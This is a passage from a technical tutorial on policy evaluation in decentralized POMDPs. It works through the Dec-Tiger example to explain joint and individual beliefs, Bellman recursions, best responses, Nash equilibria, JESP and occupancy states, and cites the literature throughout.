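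The cancellation requires a record of the actions. Suppose Bob listens at time 0 while Ann tosses a coin to decide whether to listen or open a door, and the observer learns only that both then heard left. If Ann listened, the belief should be 0.9698, and if she opened the door, it should be 0.5. The observer doesn't know which she did, so it weighs the two cases and gets 0.78. A biased coin would give a different value, so the belief depends on Ann's policy.

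### The recursion for joint histories

The joint-history value satisfies a Bellman equation of its own. Substituting the recursion for V_t(s,h) into the average gives

V_t(h) = Σ_s b(s | h) Σ_a π(a | h) [ r_i(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′,o} P(s′,o | s,a) V_{t+1}(s′,hao) ].

Since π(a | h) does not depend on s, the sum over actions can move to the front. What remains inside is the expected reward Σ_s b(s | h) r_i(s,a) and the discounted future term

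γ Σ_{s′,o} [ Σ_s b(s | h) P(s′,o | s,a) ] V_{t+1}(s′,hao).

The square bracket is the numerator of the Bayes update, so it equals P(o | h,a) b(s′ | hao). Summing over s′ then turns the history-state values at time t+1 into the joint-history value V_{t+1}(hao), and the result is

V_t(h) = Σ_a π(a | h) [ Σ_s b(s | h) r_i(s,a) + γ Σ_o P(o | h,a) V_{t+1}(hao) ], with V_T = 0.

The hidden state now appears only in the expected reward and, through the belief, in the observation probabilities. Lyu and colleagues give the action-value form of this equation for Dec-POMDPs without a time limit. Aras and Dutech give the recursion for deterministic policies and write the belief and the joint observation history as separate arguments.

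There are two ways to compute V_t(h). The first is to calculate the history-state values backwards and average them at the end. The second is to calculate the beliefs forwards from the initial distribution b_0 and then solve the new recursion backwards. The second way stores one number for each joint history rather than one for each pair of state and joint history, but these numbers hold only for the chosen b_0, while the history-state values do not depend on b_0.

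For the running three-step policy in Dec-Tiger, averaging the table of history-state values gives the following joint-history values at the last step.

| What the agents have heard by time 2 | Belief in tiger left | Joint-history value |
|---|---|---|
| Both left twice | 0.9990 | 19.93 |
| One left twice, the other one of each | 0.9698 | 5.68 |
| One left twice, the other right twice | 0.5 | −100 |
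| Both one of each | 0.5 | −2 |
| One right twice, the other one of each | 0.0302 | 5.68 |
| Both right twice | 0.0010 | 19.93 |

At time 1, suppose both agents have heard left, so the belief is 0.9698. They listen again, and the probability that both hear left is 0.9698 × 0.7225 + 0.0302 × 0.0225 = 0.7014. They hear different sides with probability 0.255 and both hear right with probability 0.0436. The recursion gives

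V_1 = −2 + 0.7014 × 19.93 + 0.255 × 5.68 + 0.0436 × (−2) = 13.34.

Averaging the history-state values directly gives the same number, 0.9698 × 14.70 + 0.0302 × (−30.325) = 13.34. By symmetry, the value is also 13.34 after both agents have heard the tiger on the right. If they have heard different sounds, the belief is 0.5 and the value is −10.775, because the history-state value is −10.775 wherever the tiger is.

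At time 0 the agents will hear the same side with probability 0.745 and different sides with probability 0.255, so

V_0 = −2 + 0.745 × 13.34 + 0.255 × (−10.775) = 5.19,

or 5.1908 without rounding, as before.

A different initial distribution changes the beliefs and the joint-history values, but in this game it does not change the value at the start. If the tiger starts on the left with probability 0.9, the value is 14.54 after both agents hear left (probability 0.6525) and 4.84 after both hear right (probability 0.0925). The second value is lower because the sounds contradict the initial belief. Together with the unchanged −10.775 for different sounds, these values again give 5.19 at the start.

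### Equal beliefs with unequal values

Updating the joint belief requires only the old belief, the joint action and the joint observation. The expected reward of a joint action and the probabilities of the next observations also depend on the joint history h only through the belief. These properties alone do not justify discarding the joint history and writing the value as V_t(b).

The table rules this out. Suppose that by the last step Ann has heard left twice and Bob has heard right twice. The belief is 0.5 because two sounds came from each side. The agents open different doors, and the value is −100. Now suppose that each has heard left and then right. The belief is again 0.5, but both agents listen and the value is −2. The observer is equally uncertain about the tiger in both cases, but can predict different actions.

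Averaging these values, weighted by how often each case occurs under the policy, would give the belief 0.5 a value that is correct for neither case and would change if the agents had acted differently earlier. The average would be −34.67, because histories in which each agent has heard left once and right once are twice as common as those in which one agent has heard left twice and the other right twice.

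Some descriptions of the joint belief can lead to this mistake. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) calls it "a sufficient statistic for joint history". A sufficient statistic keeps all the information relevant to a particular question, but this description doesn't specify the question. The omission causes no error in the paper, which defines the value of a policy on joint histories. *Multi-Robot Active Information Gathering with Periodic Communication* (2017) more carefully calls the joint belief "a sufficient statistic for the state given the joint history".

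For a single agent to act optimally using a summary of the history, the summary must give the same probabilities as the full history for the current state and for the next observation after each action (Hauskrecht, 2000, *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*). The joint belief meets both conditions if "action" is read as joint action. But these conditions are meant for a decision-maker who knows the summary and is free to choose the action. A fixed policy already determines how actions are chosen, so the summary must also give the same action probabilities as the full history, which the joint belief does not do in Dec-Tiger.

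A single agent's fixed policy can fail in the same way, but the agent loses nothing by switching to a policy that treats histories with the same belief alike. Ann and Bob cannot make that switch without communicating. After hearing left twice, for example, Ann doesn't know whether the joint belief is 0.9990, 0.9698 or 0.5.

### When the continuation is fixed

The missing information is what the agents will do next. Call this the joint continuation c: for each agent, a plan for the remaining steps that depends only on what the agent has yet to observe. Under a fixed joint policy, every joint history h determines a continuation, and the history affects future rewards only through the state and that continuation. So one can write

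V_t(h) = Σ_s b(s | h) V_t(s,c),

where V_t(s,c) is the expected reward when the agents start from state s and carry out c. Oliehoek and Amato rewrite their recursion in this form, with each continuation drawn as a tree of actions and observations. Two joint histories with the same belief and the same continuation therefore have the same value.

For a fixed c, the value is linear in the belief b. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) defines the value of a whole joint policy this way, as the average of its values from each starting state.

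After both agents have heard left in Dec-Tiger, for example, each will listen once more, then open the right door if it hears left again and otherwise listen. If the tiger is on the left with probability p, this continuation is worth

14.70p − 30.325(1 − p) = 45.025p − 30.325.

It is worth 0 at p = 0.67, 13.34 at p = 0.9698, as above, and −7.81 at p = 0.5. The belief is 0.5 if both agents opened the same door at time 0 by mistake and then both heard an uninformative "left". If they had heard different sides, the belief would also be 0.5, but their continuation would be worth −10.775.

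### When the agents share their observations

The belief is also enough when it determines the continuation, and the natural way to bring this about is communication. Suppose that after every step, each agent tells the others what it observed before anyone acts again. If the policies are randomised, the agents must also share their actions, since otherwise they could not carry out the update. Every agent then knows the joint history and can compute b. If, in addition, the policies depend on the joint history only through b, the action probabilities become π_t(a | b), and the recursion becomes

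V_t(b) = Σ_a π_t(a | b) [ Σ_s b(s) r_i(s,a) + γ Σ_o P(o | b,a) V_{t+1}(b^{ao}) ], with V_T = 0.

Here b^{ao} is the updated belief. This is the usual belief-state equation for a single agent with a fixed policy, except that the actions and observations are joint. It holds for each agent's reward separately, so the agents can have different goals. Both conditions are necessary. Agents who share everything but follow the original rule, each using only its own two sounds, would still earn −100 in one case and −2 in the other.

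The controller that listens twice and then follows the majority of the four sounds is a policy of this kind. It opens the right door if b is above 0.5, opens the left door if b is below 0.5, and listens if b is exactly 0.5. By the last step there are 16 joint observation histories but only five possible beliefs. The values are 19.93 at 0.9990, 17.89 at 0.9698 and −2 at 0.5, and the two beliefs below 0.5 mirror those above it. One step earlier, the values are 16.45 at 0.9698 and 10.82 at 0.5, which gives

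V_0 = −2 + 0.745 × 16.45 + 0.255 × 10.82 = 13.02,

the same total as the recursion over history-state values gave. It is 7.82 more than the agents earn without sharing. Sharing stops them from opening different doors, which accounts for 3.19 of the gain. The other 4.64 comes from games in which three of the four sounds agree. Without sharing, the agent that has heard one of each only listens while its partner opens a door. With sharing, it opens the same door, which raises the reward from 9 to 20 if they are right and reduces the loss from 101 to 50 if they are wrong.

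The single-agent theory behind this equation dates from the 1960s. Hauskrecht credits Karl Johan Åström's 1965 work with showing that an agent can use beliefs instead of complete histories. The current belief is no longer sufficient if observations arrive late or actions take effect with a lag. Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik showed in 1973 that, with finitely many steps left, the best achievable value is a convex function of the belief made up of finitely many linear pieces. Each piece is the value of one fixed continuation, which is linear for the reason given above. With three actions and two observations, there are 3 continuations for the last step, 3 × 3² = 27 for the last two and 3 × 27² = 2,187 for the last three, although most are never the best choice.

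Smallwood and Sondik's result concerns the maximum over policies, and the value of one fixed policy need not have this shape. At the last step, the majority rule has value 70b − 50 when b is above 0.5. This value is about −15 just above 0.5, but at exactly 0.5 the agents listen and lose only 2. The value therefore jumps and is neither linear nor convex in b.

The agents must also share all their observations without delay. Suppose each message takes one step to arrive, and that Ann has heard left twice and Bob right twice. At the last step, both know the first two sounds, which cancel out, but each knows only its own second sound. Ann therefore believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, and Bob with probability 0.15. If each opens the door that is safer under its own belief, they open different doors and lose 100. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees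 in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (2025) addresses this problem for two agents that share only part of their histories. Its algorithm accounts for the data that each agent may hold but has not shared, so that both select the same joint action even though their beliefs differ.

In *Policy Evaluation in Decentralized POMDPs with Belief Sharing*, Kayaalp, Ghadieh and Sayed (2023) have agents exchange beliefs instead of raw observations, and only with their neighbours in a network. At each step, the agents exchange one round of messages, and each agent combines what it receives with its own observation. The resulting beliefs approximate the exact joint belief, which in general requires the observations and actions of all agents and is NP-hard to compute in such networks. Kayaalp and colleagues prove that the disagreement between each agent's belief and the exact one stays bounded, and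 use the agents' beliefs to estimate the value of a fixed joint policy.

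## The value seen from one agent's own history

During play, Ann knows what she has done and heard, but not where the tiger is or what Bob has heard, so she can't compute the joint belief. If she knows Bob's policy, she can work out how likely each possibility is and average the value over them. Nair and colleagues assume that the agents receive their policies from a common planner, so each knows the others' policies but not their observations.

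### What an agent must believe

Write h_{−i} for the histories of all agents except i, so that h = (h_i, h_{−i}). Agent i's belief

b_i(s, h_{−i} | h_i)

is the probability that the hidden state is s and the other agents have histories h_{−i}, given agent i's own history. The belief includes the others' histories because their next actions depend on them.

At time 0 all histories are empty and the belief is b_0. If agent i then takes action a_i and observes o_i, Bayes' rule gives

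b_i(s′, h_{−i}a_{−i}o_{−i} | h_i a_i o_i) = Σ_s b_i(s, h_{−i} | h_i) π_{−i}(a_{−i} | h_{−i}) P(s′,o | s,a) / P(o_i | h_i, a_i).

Here a_{−i} and o_{−i} are the other agents' actions and observations, and π_{−i}(a_{−i} | h_{−i}) is the product of their action probabilities. The denominator sums the numerator over all next states and all histories the others may now have, which gives the probability that agent i observes o_i. Nair and colleagues derive this update for two agents with deterministic policies and independent observation errors. Cunha and colleagues call the same distribution a conditional occupancy state.

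The joint belief does not depend on anyone's policy, because the joint history records every action. Ann's history records only her own actions, so her belief depends on Bob's policy but not on her own. Suppose Ann listens at time 0 and hears left. If Bob's policy was to listen too, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.85. If his policy was to open a door, the tiger's position has been reset, so the sound gives no information about it and the probability is 0.5. If his policy was to choose between the two by tossing a fair coin, the probability is 0.675.

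### The individual-history value

The individual-history value is the average of the history-state values under the agent's belief:

V_t(h_i) = Σ_{s,h_{−i}} b_i(s, h_{−i} | h_i) V_t(s,h).

It is the reward that agent i can expect from time t on, given only what it has done and observed itself. Suppose both agents follow the running three-step policy in Dec-Tiger, and Ann has heard left once. There are four cases:

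| Tiger | Bob heard | Probability | History-state value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.7225 | 14.70 |
| Left | Right | 0.1275 | −10.775 |
| Right | Left | 0.0225 | −30.325 |
| Right | Right | 0.1275 | −10.775 |

The average is 7.1908. By symmetry, Ann's history has the same value if she has heard "right". Listening at time 0 adds a reward of −2, so the value of the joint policy is 5.1908.

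Ann is 85 per cent sure that the tiger is on the left, but the value also depends on what Bob has heard and on his policy. Suppose a fault in the first step made both agents hear the same sound, right or wrong, while the second sounds were independent as usual. Ann would still be 85 per cent sure, but Bob would certainly have heard left too, and the value would be 0.85 × 14.70 + 0.15 × (−30.325) = 7.95. Or suppose the sounds are independent throughout but Bob's policy is to listen at every step. Ann is still 85 per cent sure, but Bob will never open a door with her, and the value is only 1.72.

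Averaging the joint-history values also gives 7.19. Lyu and colleagues prove, for action values, that the individual-history value is the average of the joint-history values over what the other agents may have done and observed. Bob has also heard left with probability 0.745, so the average is 0.745 × 13.34 + 0.255 × (−10.775) = 7.19.

The individual-history value has its own recursion. The derivation follows the one for joint histories, with b_i in place of the joint belief. Averaging the immediate reward over everything agent i does not know, including the others' next actions, gives

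R_i(h_i, a_i) = Σ_{s,h_{−i}} b_i(s, h_{−i} | h_i) Σ_{a_{−i}} π_{−i}(a_{−i} | h_{−i}) r_i(s,a),

which is the reward that agent i expects from action a_i. The recursion is then

V_t(h_i) = Σ_{a_i} π_i(a_i | h_i) [ R_i(h_i, a_i) + γ Σ_{o_i} P(o_i | h_i, a_i) V_{t+1}(h_i a_i o_i) ], with V_T = 0.

Lyu and colleagues state the action-value form for Dec-POMDPs without a time limit and use it to analyse critics that take only one agent's history as input.

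This equation has the same form as the one for a single agent, but R_i and P(o_i | h_i, a_i) both depend on the other agents' policies. If Bob changes his policy, even at a step that has already passed, Ann may have to recompute both.

### The best action against fixed policies

As long as the other agents' policies stay fixed, agent i really does face a single-agent problem. Its hidden state is the pair (s, h_{−i}). When the agent takes action a_i, this pair moves to (s′, h_{−i}a_{−i}o_{−i}) and the agent observes o_i with probability

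π_{−i}(a_{−i} | h_{−i}) P(s′,o | s,a).

This depends only on the current pair and the agent's action, so the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is a POSG with one agent. Cunha and colleagues put the whole joint history into the hidden state, including the agent's own part. That makes no difference, because the agent already knows its own part.

A program for solving POMDPs may require the transition and observation probabilities separately. The observation probability must then be the probability of o_i given the others' new observations, which are already part of the new hidden state. In the author version of their book, Oliehoek and Amato instead print the joint probability of all the observations, which counts the others' observations twice. In Dec-Tiger, when both agents hear correctly, their formula would give 0.7225 instead of the correct 0.85.

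A policy that gives agent i the highest possible value against the others' fixed policies is a best response. Cunha and colleagues prove that its value satisfies

V*_t(h_i) = max_{a_i} [ R_i(h_i, a_i) + γ Σ_{o_i} P(o_i | h_i, a_i) V*_{t+1}(h_i a_i o_i) ], with V*_T = 0.

The only change from the previous recursion is that a maximum replaces the average over the agent's own actions. The proof splits the agent's remaining policy into an action now and a separate plan for each observation that may follow. The agent will know which observation it received, so it can choose each plan separately, and the maximum over plans can move inside the expectation. The maximum also relies on the agent's own policy cancelling from its belief, so that changing what Ann will do after one history doesn't change the probabilities she assigns to Bob's histories. Randomising doesn't help her, since some deterministic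 policy is always among the best against fixed policies.

Suppose Ann has heard left twice and one step remains. Her belief and the rewards for two of her actions are:

| Tiger | Bob heard | Probability | Ann opens right | Ann listens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left twice | 0.7007 | 20 | 9 |
| Left | One of each | 0.2473 | 9 | −2 |
| Left | Right twice | 0.0218 | −100 | −101 |
| Right | Left twice | 0.0007 | −50 | −101 |
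| Right | One of each | 0.0077 | −101 | −2 |
| Right | Right twice | 0.0218 | −100 | 9 |

On average, opening the right door is worth 11.06, listening is worth 3.72, and opening the left door is worth −95.70. The policy prescribes opening the right door, which is the best action here.

Oliehoek and Amato mention a simpler approximation, which treats the other agents' influence as noise. Ann might note that Bob opens each door at the last step in 37.25 per cent of games and listens in the rest, and assume that his choice is independent of where the tiger is. She would then value opening the right door at −29.14 instead of 11.06. She would still choose the right door, because she would value listening at −34.78 and opening the left door at about −80, but her estimate would be useless for deciding whether the policy is good.

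Histories that lead to the same belief b_i have the same best responses. If Ann has heard one sound from each side, her belief is the same whichever came first, and listening is best. Listening has a value of 3.72, compared with −42.32 for opening either door. Oliehoek and Amato describe how search programs use this property to merge histories.

### Testing for a Nash equilibrium

The best-response equation gives a test for whether a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium. Solving the equation for one agent, with the other agents' policies fixed, gives V*_0(∅). The difference between V*_0(∅) and V_i(π), the agent's value under the joint policy, is the most that the agent could gain by deviating alone. The joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if this difference is zero for every agent.

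The running policy passes this test. At the last step, Ann's prescribed action is best after every pair of sounds she can have heard. At time 1, after hearing left, listening again is worth 7.19. If she opened the right door instead, she would expect −7.5 immediately, and the tiger's position would reset without Bob noticing. Bob might then open a door based on sounds that no longer indicate where the tiger is, and the best Ann could do at the last step would be to listen, for an expected −24. Opening the right door is therefore worth −31.5 in total, and opening the left door is worth −108.5. At time 0, opening a door while Bob listens gives an expected reward of −46. The remaining two steps can add at most 9 + 20 = 29, so this can't beat the policy's 5.19 either. Ann's best response is therefore worth what she already gets, and the same holds for Bob by symmetry.

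Garrido-Merchán proves that an optimal joint policy for a team always passes this test, because if one agent could gain by deviating alone, the whole team would gain. But a joint policy that passes may be far from optimal. Suppose both agents in Dec-Tiger open the left door at every step. The tiger's position resets each time, so they never learn where it is, and their average reward is −15 per step. If one agent listened instead, the team's average reward for that step would be −46, and if one opened the right-hand door, it would be −100. Neither agent gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, with a value of −45 over three steps.

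The gap between the value of an equilibrium and the value of the best joint policy has no upper limit. In Garrido-Merchán's example, two agents each choose between two actions. They receive nothing if both choose the first, a reward of K if both choose the second, and a penalty if their choices differ. Both choosing the first action is an equilibrium however large K is, because an agent that switches alone incurs the penalty.

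### Improving a team one agent at a time

Nair and colleagues use best responses in a search method called Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP). It starts from a random joint policy, replaces one agent's policy with a best response to the others, then moves to the next agent. It stops when no agent can improve by changing only its own policy, so the result is a Nash equilibrium. The search must end because all agents share one reward, so the team's value never falls, and there are finitely many deterministic policies.

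The Bellman equation makes each of these steps much faster. One version of JESP found a best response by evaluating every possible policy of the agent. For three-step Dec-Tiger, this took about 318 seconds on a 2003 desktop computer. The version that solved the best-response equation took too little time to measure, and it solved the seven-step problem in 30 seconds. Its running time still grows exponentially with the horizon, because it has to consider every observation history of the other agents for each history of the agent.

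With the standard Dec-Tiger rewards, JESP found an optimal joint policy for two and three steps. With Nair and colleagues' second reward table and two steps, it sometimes stopped at a worse one. In that table, opening the right-hand door together carries no penalty even if the tiger is behind it. Two agents who always do so earn an average of 10 per step, or 20 in total, which is optimal. Two agents who always listen earn −4 in total, but neither can improve on that by changing policy alone, because opening a door without the other is too dangerous. Nair and colleagues reached the optimum by restarting the search from other random policies, though in a larger game nobody may know how many restarts are enough.

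If the agents have different rewards, one agent's best response can make another worse off, and Oliehoek and Amato warn that the search may never converge. For example, if Ann wants to choose the same door as Bob and Bob wants to choose a different one, each best response gives the other agent a reason to switch.

### When the other agents' policies are not known

All of this requires the agent to know the others' policies, and it may not know them even when they are its teammates. Garrido-Merchán describes two agents who must send the same one of two symbols. One training run may settle on the first symbol and another on the second. Each pair scores perfectly, but an agent from the first run paired with one from the second scores nothing.

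The requirement is easy to relax if the agent knows which policies the others might follow and how likely each is. The policy they are following then becomes part of the hidden state. Suppose Bob follows the running policy with probability 1/2 and otherwise always listens. The two policies differ only at the last step, so Ann can't tell them apart before then. After hearing left twice, she should value opening the right door at 8.37, the average of 11.06 and 5.68, and listening at 0.86, the average of 3.72 and −2. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) uses the same construction for games in which the agents see the state but not which strategies their opponents have drawn. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) studies how to switch among a fixed library of policies when the opponent's number of reasoning steps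 is unknown.

In Bernstein and colleagues' dynamic programming method, an agent's belief is a distribution over the hidden state and the plans the other agents may follow for the remaining steps. The method does not require the others' policies or their probabilities as input. It starts with one-step plans for the last step and extends them by adding earlier steps one at a time. After each extension, it discards an agent's plan if, for every belief the agent could hold, some other plan is at least as good. Discarding one agent's plans leaves the other agents with fewer possibilities to consider, so more of their plans may be discarded too.

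At the last step of Dec-Tiger, the method can't discard any plans, because each action is best under some belief. Listening is best for Ann if she has no idea where the tiger is and thinks Bob will listen. Opening either door is best if she thinks that door is safe and that Bob will open it too. In a game where two computers share a broadcast channel, the method kept only about 1 per cent of the four-step plans it would have had without discarding any.

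Under a fixed joint policy, each of Bob's histories implies a plan for the remaining steps, so Ann's belief about his histories also gives her a belief about his plans. The belief about plans may cover fewer possibilities. At the last step, Bob has four possible sequences of sounds but only three plans, because he listens after either of the mixed sequences. To compute b_i, an agent must know the others' policies from the start of the game, and it then has a single belief. Bernstein and colleagues assume knowledge only of the game, so they have to consider every possible belief.

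*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) describes interactive POMDPs, in which an agent instead predicts the others from a model of how they think. Its belief covers the hidden state and the others' abilities, preferences and beliefs. If Ann models Bob as someone who reasons the same way, his beliefs include beliefs about her, which include beliefs about him, and so on without end. In practice, modelers stop this nesting at a finite level. An agent at level 0 has beliefs only about the state, and an agent at level k has beliefs about the state and about agents of level k−1 or lower. So Ann doesn't need to know Bob's policy, but she does need initial probabilities for his possible models, and someone has to choose the level at which the reasoning stops.

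Garrido-Merchán presents this endless series as a general consequence of partial observability with several agents. It arises when Ann has to work out how Bob will decide. If she knows his policy, one level of belief is enough, because whatever Bob believes about her, his policy and history determine the probabilities of his actions.

Nesting also requires a lot of computation. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) lists three difficulties: beliefs about beliefs may have infinitely many dimensions, the number of policies grows exponentially with the horizon, and each further level of nesting makes both problems worse. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, reduce the first difficulty by representing the beliefs at every level with random samples, but this does not reduce the number of policies.

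## The value of a distribution over states and joint histories

Unlike Ann, a planner who fixes all the policies before play begins knows what every agent will do after every history but has no observations. In Dec-Tiger, the planner can't know where the tiger will be at time 1 or what the agents will have heard, but can calculate the probability of each combination.

### The occupancy state

The occupancy state μ_t is the probability distribution over pairs of hidden state and joint history at time t, given the initial distribution and the decision rules used so far:

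μ_t(s,h) = Pr(s_t = s, h_t = h | b_0, π_0, …, π_{t−1}).

At time 0 every history is empty, so μ_0 is just b_0. If the agents follow decision rule π_t, the next occupancy state is

μ_{t+1}(s′,hao) = Σ_s μ_t(s,h) π_t(a | h) P(s′,o | s,a).

We write τ(μ_t,π_t) for this new distribution. The update applies one step of the Markov chain on pairs to all the pairs at once. The term "occupancy state" comes from the conference paper *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs* by Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2013). In a 2016 article with the same title, Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues prove that the update holds for deterministic policies, where π_t(a | h) is 1 or 0. Cunha and colleagues prove it for randomised policies.

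In the running example both agents listen at time 0, so the occupancy state at time 1 has eight entries. Each row holds the numerators from the Bayes update for one joint history:

| What the agents have heard | Tiger left | Tiger right |
|---|---|---|
| Both left | 0.36125 | 0.01125 |
| Ann left, Bob right | 0.06375 | 0.06375 |
| Ann right, Bob left | 0.06375 | 0.06375 |
| Both right | 0.01125 | 0.36125 |

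These numbers are the same every time the agents play the game, but the joint belief depends on what the agents hear, because it comes from dividing one row by its total. The occupancy update keeps every possible observation, weighted by its probability, so it needs no division and is deterministic once the decision rule is fixed.

Oliehoek and Amato make the same point by describing the planner as a single agent in a separate process, where its actions are joint decision rules and its only observation is a constant "null" signal. The planner's belief is the occupancy state, which changes deterministically because the signal carries no information.

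Unlike the joint belief after a given history, the occupancy state depends on the policy. If either agent opens a door at time 0, all eight entries become 0.125. (The histories here list only the sounds.)

Different policies can therefore lead to the same distribution. Oliehoek (2013), in *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs*, counted the distinct distributions. In Dec-Tiger, the 9 joint decision rules for time 0 produce only 2 distributions at time 1, the one in the table above and the flat one. The 729 deterministic joint policies for the first two steps produce only 20 distributions at time 2.

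At time 1 an agent may listen after either sound, only after left, only after right, or never. The next distribution depends only on the set of joint observations that lead both agents to listen. There are 3 × 3 = 9 such sets when each agent listens after at least one sound, plus the empty set when either agent never listens. Each of the 2 distributions at time 1 therefore leads to 10 at time 2, for a total of 20. In a firefighting benchmark, by contrast, Oliehoek found that all 729 joint policies for the first two steps produce different distributions.

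### Its value under a fixed continuation

Suppose the agents will follow the decision rules π_t, …, π_{T−1} from time t on. The value of an occupancy state μ is the average of the history-state values:

v_t(μ) = Σ_{s,h} μ(s,h) V_t(s,h).

In Dec-Tiger at time 1, multiplying each of the eight probabilities by its history-state value and adding gives

v_1(μ_1) = 2 × [ 0.36125 × 14.70 + 2 × 0.06375 × (−10.775) + 0.01125 × (−30.325) ] = 7.1908.

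The factor of 2 in front accounts for the tiger's two possible positions. Subtracting the penalty of 2 for listening at time 0 leaves 5.1908, as before.

The values of occupancy states have their own Bellman equation. Replacing V_t(s,h) by its recursion gives

v_t(μ) = Σ_{s,h} μ(s,h) Σ_a π_t(a | h) [ r_i(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′,o} P(s′,o | s,a) V_{t+1}(s′,hao) ].

The reward terms add up to the expected reward at time t,

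ρ(μ,π_t) = Σ_{s,h} μ(s,h) Σ_a π_t(a | h) r_i(s,a).

In the remaining terms, the factor multiplying V_{t+1}(s′,hao) is γ Σ_s μ(s,h) π_t(a | h) P(s′,o | s,a). Apart from γ, this is the entry for (s′,hao) in the updated distribution τ(μ,π_t). The remaining terms therefore add up to γ v_{t+1}(τ(μ,π_t)), and

v_t(μ) = ρ(μ,π_t) + γ v_{t+1}(τ(μ,π_t)), with v_T = 0.

The distribution μ accounts for all the randomness in the game, so there is only one next occupancy state and the equation doesn't average over several.

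The occupancy state meets the conditions that *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) sets for a summary of past information. The planner can compute it, and together with the next joint decision rule it determines the next occupancy state and the expected reward.

#### Linearity

Take two occupancy states μ and μ′ at the same time and mix them with weights λ and 1−λ. Then

v_t(λμ + (1−λ)μ′) = λ v_t(μ) + (1−λ) v_t(μ′).

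This holds because the values V_t(s,h) depend on the game and on the decision rules from time t on, which are the same for both distributions. The sum that defines v_t therefore splits into two sums, and the weights factor out. Cunha and colleagues state this result for each agent's reward in a POSG.

For example, suppose one coin toss decides whether both agents listen or both open the right door at time 0. Afterwards they follow the running policy and ignore the coin. The occupancy state at time 1 is halfway between the distribution in the table, whose value is 7.19, and the flat distribution, whose value is −9.29. Its value is therefore −1.05. If each agent tosses its own coin instead, both listen in a quarter of games, and at least one opens a door in the rest. The value is then 0.25 × 7.19 + 0.75 × (−9.29) = −5.17.

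The value is linear only if the continuation stays the same. If the planner may choose the best continuation for each distribution, the value is convex in general.

Linearity also limits how much an error in the distribution can change the value. Dibangoye and colleagues (2013) measure the distance between two occupancy states by how much probability must be moved to turn one into the other. Under a fixed continuation, their values differ by at most this distance times the gap between the highest and lowest history-state values. Turning the flat distribution into the one in the table requires moving 2 × (0.36125 − 0.125) = 0.4725 of the probability. The history-state values at time 1 span 45.025, so the limit is 21.27. The actual difference is 16.48.

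### Distributions forward, values backward

There are now two ways to evaluate a joint policy. One can start from the last step and compute V_t(s,h) backwards, then average at time 0. Or one can start from b_0, compute each occupancy state in turn, and add up the expected rewards. One can also do part of each and stop anywhere in the middle. Let

F_t = ρ(μ_0,π_0) + γ ρ(μ_1,π_1) + … + γ^{t−1} ρ(μ_{t−1},π_{t−1})

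be the expected reward before time t. Then F_t + γ^t v_t(μ_t) is the same for every t. Moving from t to t+1 adds γ^t ρ(μ_t,π_t) to the first term and, by the recursion, removes the same amount from the second.

| Time t | Expected reward before t | Value from t on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.1908 | 5.1908 |
| 1 | −2 | 7.1908 | 5.1908 |
| 2 | −4 | 9.1908 | 5.1908 |
| 3 | 5.1908 | 0 | 5.1908 |

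The reason is easy to see in the matrix notation of the 2013 paper, where μ_t is a row vector, V_{t+1} is a column vector, and P_t is the matrix of transition probabilities between pairs under π_t. The forward computation is (μ_t P_t) V_{t+1} and the backward computation is μ_t (P_t V_{t+1}), which are equal because matrix multiplication is associative.

The occupancy state μ_t depends only on the decision rules before time t, and V_{t+1} depends only on those after it. A planner who wants to change the rule at time t alone can therefore keep both. Suppose that at time 1 each agent opens the door opposite its first sound, and the other two decision rules of the running policy stay as they are. The occupancy state at time 1 gives an expected reward of

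0.7225 × 20 + 0.255 × (−100) + 0.0225 × (−50) = −12.175.

The tiger's position then resets, and the second sound gives no information about it. The existing table of values for time 2 gives an average of −27.25 if the first sounds agreed and −48.50 if they didn't, or −32.67 overall. With the −2 from time 0, the total is −46.84.

The reward so far has to be recorded separately if the histories list only sounds. If both agents open the right-hand door at time 0, they earn −15 on average, and if they open different doors, they earn −100. Both choices lead to the same flat occupancy state at time 1. That distribution is enough to compute what the agents will earn under a continuation that uses only the sounds, but not what they have already earned.

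### One agent's histories and everything else

An occupancy state also contains what each agent will believe during play. For agent i, it splits into two factors,

μ(s,h) = μ_i(h_i) b_i(s, h_{−i} | h_i), where μ_i(h_i) = Σ_{s,h_{−i}} μ(s,h).

The marginal μ_i(h_i) is the probability that agent i has history h_i. The conditional part b_i is the agent's belief about the state and the other agents' histories. Grouping the sum for v_t(μ) in the same way gives

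v_t(μ) = Σ_{h_i} μ_i(h_i) V_t(h_i),

so the value of an occupancy state is also the average of one agent's individual-history values.

Suppose the tiger starts on the left with probability 0.9. Ann then hears left at time 1 with probability 0.78. Her history has a value of 10.41 if she hears left and −4.21 if she hears right. The value is lower after right because right contradicts what she expected. The average is 0.78 × 10.41 + 0.22 × (−4.21) = 7.19, the same as with equal initial probabilities.

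Ann's belief does not depend on her own policy, so the conditional part depends only on the initial distribution and the other agents' past decision rules, while the marginal depends on every agent's past decision rules. Cunha and colleagues show that if the other agents' policies stay fixed and Ann always plays a best response, her value is still linear in the marginal. She can choose her best continuation separately after each of her histories, so the choice doesn't depend on how likely each history is.

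Papers name the two parts differently. Cunha and colleagues use "marginal occupancy state" for the distribution over one agent's histories, while Escudie, Sabatelli and colleagues (2025), in *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs*, use it for the conditional part.

The split also shows when one can shorten the table without changing the value. If the occupancy state has one column for each of Ann's histories and two columns are proportional, those two histories give her the same belief. In the running example, the columns for left-then-right and right-then-left are proportional at time 2. The policy also acts the same after both histories, so one can merge them. Merging histories for both agents reduces the table from 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 entries to 2 × 3 × 3 = 18.

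### Public observations

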